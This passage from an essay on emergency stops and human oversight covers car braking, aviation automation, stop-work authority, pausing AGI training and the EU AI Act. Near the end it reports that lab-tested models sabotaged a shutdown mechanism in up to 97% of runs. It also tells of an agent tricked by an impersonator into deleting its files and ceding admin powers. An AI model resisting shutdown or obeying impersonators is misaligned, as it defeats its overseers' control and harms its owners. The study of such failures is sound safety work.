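| Warning and automatic braking | 50% | 56% |

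The warning alerts the driver to the danger but leaves the braking to them. For every 1,000 of these crashes that unequipped cars would have had, cars with a warning would have had about 730, and cars that could also brake automatically about 500. Better detection therefore prevented more than a quarter of the crashes, and automatic braking prevented nearly a third of those that remained. The comparison is imperfect because different makers fitted different systems and careful people may be more likely to buy them.

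In a later study, Cicchino found that automatic braking systems that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lights.

The US Air Force also removed the person from the final step when it began using an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. By 2023 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and helped to develop the system, credited it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

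One of those pilots was a student who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. His jet dived towards the ground while his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. The instructor had seen the danger and knew the right response but, unlike the software, he couldn't operate the student's controls.

Pilots tend to hate a system that takes the controls for no reason, so the designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system waits until almost the last moment when a recovery will still work, and the pilot can override it. Waiting this long should keep needless activations rare, though a count of lives saved doesn't measure them.

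### When the automatic action is wrong

Cars have less room for this kind of caution. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a driver annoyed by false stops may switch the system off. Some cars do brake without reason. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of sudden, unexpected braking in nine months. That is less than one complaint per 1,000 cars, though most owners who experience a false stop presumably don't report it to a regulator.

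A stopped system can also be more dangerous than it looks. Perez recounts how, in July 2013, a train driver parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes, so the train depended partly on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air slowly leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Shutting down the locomotive was the correct response to an engine fire, but nobody restored the air pressure that had been helping to hold the train.

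The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear case of automation overriding people who were right. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail, relying on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots pulled up. The Lion Air captain countered the software more than 20 times before handing over to his first officer. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

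The pilots had the authority to switch off the motor that moved the tail, and a crew on the same Lion Air aircraft had done so the day before the crash. But before the first accident, Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. It had assumed a crew would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds, and it had evidence that this assumption was wrong. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

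Knowing about the switch wasn't always enough. The Ethiopian crew used it, but then couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, and the software pushed the nose down again.

China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Europe's regulator followed on 12 March and the US regulator on 13 March. Before the aircraft flew passengers again, Boeing had to make the software compare two sensors, limit how often it could act and leave pilots with enough control to overpower it. All three changes resemble features that the Air Force's designers had prioritized from the start. Automation should sometimes be able to overrule a pilot, as the automatic pull-up over Arizona did when it changed the aircraft's path. But such a system needs better evidence than one sensor can provide, and people need to know how to stop it.

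### Remedies that make the problem worse

The MAX software was itself meant as a remedy. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) reports that it was supposed to smooth out differences from earlier 737s, and that Boeing insisted pilots moving to the new model needed no extra training. The software was intended to reduce what pilots had to learn, but it left them facing a failure they had never heard of.

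Hollnagel and Dekker apply Bainbridge's term "irony", a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve, well beyond automation. Training can teach people only what a job is expected to require, which leaves them stuck when the job changes. Real work always differs a little from the work that procedures describe, and following a procedure in an unusual situation can be more dangerous than departing from it. On Piper Alpha, for example, the people who waited in the living quarters were following their emergency plan more closely than the people who jumped.

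Cook and Woods (1996) followed anaesthetic teams who had new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, the staff had to relabel channels and rearrange the screen so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, though the machine never displayed it until they had set it up. The equipment worked because staff compensated for its design, and a rule against improvising would have made it work less well.

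Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that variation in how people work is an asset, and that few of the usual remedies would work without it. This helps explain the Hudson River landing, where Sullenberger started the backup generator long before the checklist reached it. It is less helpful for Marshall, where departing from the ten-minute limit caused most of the spill. Their paper makes an argument but does not report a trial, and it gives no way to tell beforehand which departures will turn out well.

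It also doesn't show that remedies usually backfire. Automatic braking roughly halved one kind of crash. Some drivers who have it may well pay less attention, but Cicchino's figure already includes any resulting harm. Counting outcomes is the best protection against the problem Hollnagel and Dekker describe, because the count includes the effects of changes that nobody foresaw. They suggest another protection, which is to ask workers what obstacles the organisation puts in their way. This takes little effort and might have revealed the rearranged screens in a day.

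### Triggers agreed in advance

A company can decide in advance which reading calls for which action, so that whoever sees the reading acts without needing permission. In the hypothetical gas leak, a rule that the operator closes the valve whenever two detectors exceed a set level would make the six-minute call unnecessary. The supervisor would still have a say in the rule, but months earlier, when there is time to think.

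Railways have done this for more than a century. Perez found the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898. If a train stopped where a following train might hit it, the guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, whatever he thought of the situation. If no further signal came, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Engine drivers, guards and gatekeepers all carried the charges and could use them without calling anyone first.

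The trigger has to be hard for the person to dispute. Enbridge's ten-minute limit applied only if controllers were uncertain, and they felt certain. Nearly all airline crews on unstable approaches land anyway, despite a fairly clear rule against it. So an agreed trigger removes the need for a phone call, but the person still has to decide whether to act. Perez notes that aviation has added automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. An airline could also ask each crew that continued an unstable approach to explain why, which would make continuing slightly more trouble than going around.

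Some industries give workers less than full authority to stop operations. Since 2017, Californian refineries have had to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit decides whether to order one. This is a reasonable compromise where a badly managed shutdown can itself release gas. However, a worker who smells gas must then persuade the operator, and so faces the difficulties found in the speaking-up experiments.

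Giving everyone the authority to stop a machine isn't enough if they don't think to use it. At Davis station near Boston in February 2026, an escalator trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to press it. The button and the rule letting anyone press it hadn't changed when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, but this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, especially since riders would have learned the same lesson from news of the death.

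Publicizing emergency controls also has a drawback, because people may misuse them. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator stop buttons inconspicuous because it feared that pranksters would make riders fall. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Those delays seem tolerable if they allow passengers to find the alarm when they need it.

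### Pausing an AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies similar ideas to a hypothetical project in which the US government has taken control of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could immediately halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger.

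Keeping the run halted would require more senior approval as time passed. The employee might have to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, it would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing was safe. The project would also set thresholds in advance, so that certain dangerous capabilities required a halt regardless of anyone's opinion of them.

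This arrangement keeps the delay from a mistaken pause short. If each needless pause delayed a 100-day training run by an hour, 24 of them would delay it by one day. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone might use pauses to sabotage the project, but thinks the early need for senior approval would limit the damage. A saboteur could keep asking for pauses, but would soon attract attention. She also considers letting staff only request a pause, which would be safer against sabotage but worse if control could be lost within minutes.

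The plan could fail because the employee would rely on a designated colleague to stop the run. That colleague would stay away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. If the colleague simply obeys, the delay is only as long as a phone call. But if the colleague can refuse, or is asleep as the officials in Kerr County were, the project has the same problem that the supervisor created in the gas leak.

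The proposal draws on expert interviews and on precedents such as stop-work authority and Toyota's cord, which lets any assembly worker stop the line. Nobody has tried the proposal, and workers with stop-work authority often don't use it. A real project would need to rehearse pauses and reward people for calling them, even when they turn out to be mistaken. The thresholds also need work because, as Hastings-Woodhouse accepts, researchers don't yet know how to define or test for many of the capabilities that should trigger a halt.

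### Who may halt an AI agent

Pausing a training run is relatively simple because one organisation controls the computers. An AI agent at work may depend on several companies. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt it, and five of them show the difficulty well:

| What someone could halt | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Instructions already issued |
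| The agent's access to a tool | The company using the agent | The agent may try another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | Someone can restart the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program, with requests already sent |
| The electricity | A utility or data centre | Effects of completed payments and messages |

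Perez argues that lawmakers have focused on the stop button and neglected who may press it. In a survey of 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, he found only seven with a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of these provided a way to halt a running system.

He also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI reportedly caused harm. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept involved no stop. In 632 cases a stop was possible but didn't happen, and in 506 of those (80%) legal authority was missing. The technical means of stopping an AI system were more often missing when it acted physically or autonomously.

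This supports the view that authority is the main problem less strongly than it appears to, because most of the 506 cases concerned things like deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring. The typical case involves a harmful service that no institution had clear power to shut down, which differs from an operator at a control panel waiting for approval. The data also come from a collection of harms, so the 80% figure has the same weakness as one drawn from a file of accident reports.

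Perez argues that the developer usually knows the most about a dangerous system and has the most to lose from stopping it. He wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models, and he wants companies that use a system to report serious incidents to the regulator and the provider at the same time. If such a company presents credible evidence, he thinks the regulator should have to give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Under his proposal, a public agency could also order cloud companies and other infrastructure operators to interrupt an AI agent when serious harm is imminent.

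A dispute in June 2026 shows why the standard of evidence matters. The US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, citing a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It objected that the weakness was narrow and already known. The government published no specific finding, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, and worldwide access returned on 1 July.

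An impostor can also trigger a wrong stop. In one case that Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative powers because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. By contrast, some models in laboratory tests by Schlatter and colleagues sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. Those scenarios were artificial, and such behaviour was much less common in a more realistic benchmark. Perez sensibly concludes from both problems that the system should verify who is giving the command, and that the stop should rely on controls outside the agent, such as cancelling its passwords.

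Perez says that a law must settle who is liable for a wrongful stop, but his proposed reforms are mostly meant to prevent wrongful stops. They would require an emergency order to give reasons, affect other users as little as possible, expire after a short period and be open to prompt review. They don't settle who would compensate a hospital whose scheduling agent was shut down for a day by mistake. An employee who could be sued personally for halting an agent has a strong reason to call a supervisor first. A law could avoid this by making the employer or the agency bear the cost of an honest mistake, as a company already does when an operator shuts down a plant because of a false alarm.

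### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that requires human oversight. It divides this duty between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and ignore or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

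Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions.

Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, at least two competent people must separately verify certain identifications by biometric systems, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on them. Verifying the match separately should make the two checks less dependent on each other. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

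As written, the Act covers authority and most of readiness, which is more than many industrial rules do. But it sets no minimum response time for the overseer and doesn't require anyone to test whether the overseer catches errors. Perez adds that the Act doesn't define a safe state, and that no public authority can press the stop button. A deployer may also struggle to know when to suspend a system, because the provider writes the instructions and holds most of the information.

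None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, only days before the old deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

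| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation cites late technical standards and slow national authorities as reasons for the delay. It also weakened a separate duty that covers staff who work with any AI system. Companies no longer have to ensure that these people understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support their learning. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the law's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding and that the delay only gave Brussels more time.

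### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they have two connected flaws. The first is that people are bad at catching the mistakes these policies rely on them to catch. The second is that the policies make a faulty algorithm look acceptable because a person is supposedly checking it. Agencies and vendors can then adopt tools they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and blame the overseer afterwards.

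Much of the evidence on automation bias supports his claim about people. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, and the case against oversight rules depends on how much the rules increase the use of flawed systems. Suppose that without a rule, governments would use 100 flawed systems, each making ten harmful decisions. Overseers who caught 15% of these decisions would cut the total from 1,000 to 850. But if the reassurance of having overseers led governments to use 120 flawed systems, the total would be 1,020, slightly more than with no rule. A survey of policies can't show whether the real increase is 20%, 2% or zero.

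There are decent reasons to keep the rules in the meantime. Even poor overseers catch some failures, as the physicians did when the heart-sound AI stopped working. A legal duty to give overseers authority also strengthens the position of an employee whose manager expects every recommendation to be approved, because the company is then breaking the law. Repealing the rules wouldn't by itself stop anyone from using flawed systems, and some of those systems would then run without any human oversight.

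Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before they start. The demand for evidence would fit fairly easily into the EU's rules. A company could plant known errors in a hiring system's recommendations, as airports insert pictures of guns into baggage X-rays, and report how many its overseers caught and how many good recommendations they wrongly rejected. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to support the rules for high-risk systems, so they can still ask for such a test in the others.
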